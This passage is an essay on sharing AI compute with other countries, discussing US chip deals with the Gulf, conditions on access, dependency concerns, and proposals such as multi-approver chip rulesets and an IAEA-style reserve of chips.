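Some conditions have little to do with the safety of the chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes requiring Gulf states to limit their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies to keep their access to American chips. In 2024, the venture-capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Ending such investments might slow a competitor, but it wouldn't prevent the theft or misuse of chips in the Gulf.

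Dennis and colleagues observe that how people judge this kind of pressure depends on why they support sharing. Someone who wants countries to control their own technological future sees it as a drawback, while a government seeking influence may see it as an advantage. The criticism of the UAE rule fits the second view. Leber and colleagues call control over compute a potentially very valuable geopolitical asset and complain that Washington gave it away for too little in return.

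One way to tell a safeguard from coercion is to ask whether the condition reduces a risk that comes from the shared technology itself. Audits and limits on resale clearly do. G42's removal of Chinese hardware probably did too, since the hardware might have given outsiders a way into its networks. The case for requiring G42 to sell its Chinese investments is weaker.

Even reasonable safeguards limit self-determination. A government that has to show foreign officials how it uses its chips can't easily keep its research priorities private or decide for itself which risks are acceptable. Companies can have similar power over their customers. Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West argued in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that control of compute is concentrated in a few firms, on which the rest of the industry depends.

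Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object to the idea of "sharing" because they think it may mirror dependency. Under earlier health agreements, the "Global Majority" (roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live) supplied genetic resources for research but usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI to follow the same pattern if the United States and China use access to compete for allies. Countries can turn to several middle powers for foreign aid, but those powers have a weaker role in supplying AI.

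This history is a good reason to distrust vague promises, though it doesn't show that every agreement will fail. The UAE received better terms over time, partly because it had a lot to offer. Its embassy describes a $1.4 trillion economic and technology framework with the United States. A poor country that can offer neither money nor a strategic location should expect less favourable terms.

Access is also easy to take back. In 18 months, US policy towards the UAE went from a planned quota to individual licences and then to an exemption for selected buyers. The latest change favoured the UAE, but Leber and colleagues warn that a new administration might reverse it. A health ministry would struggle to plan a ten-year programme around rules that change this often.

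### Making access more dependable

Recipients would be better protected if no single supplier could change the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers to agree, or a supermajority to vote in favor, before a FlexHEG chip accepts a new ruleset. A baseline ruleset would serve as a fallback and a "bill of rights".

Governments could get some of this protection without new hardware. An agreement could list the reasons for cutting off access, require several months' notice except in an emergency, and let an independent panel decide whether a breach had occurred. The supplier could still ignore the panel, but doing so would be more politically damaging.

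Guaranteed supply addresses a different fear, that a country will keep its promises and lose access anyway. The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that complies with IAEA safeguards can buy from the reserve if a political dispute or other disruption cuts off its normal supply. A compute pool could similarly reserve chips for running essential public services. A share of 200 H100s might keep several hospitals' systems working while their government looked for another supplier, without adding much to anyone's ability to train a frontier model.

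Recipients may also get better terms by negotiating together. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its large market to demand access to frontier models and the resources to develop such systems locally, and that regional alliances might give smaller countries similar influence. However, India might use its influence mainly for its own benefit.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk sharing. Donors could immediately fund basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for health, education or farming, while governments discuss more ambitious agreements in a forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and many lack the internet access needed to use any AI model. Reliable internet and a tool for diagnosing crop disease wouldn't let a country train its own frontier models, but a donor could provide them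 without inspecting data centres or tracking chips.
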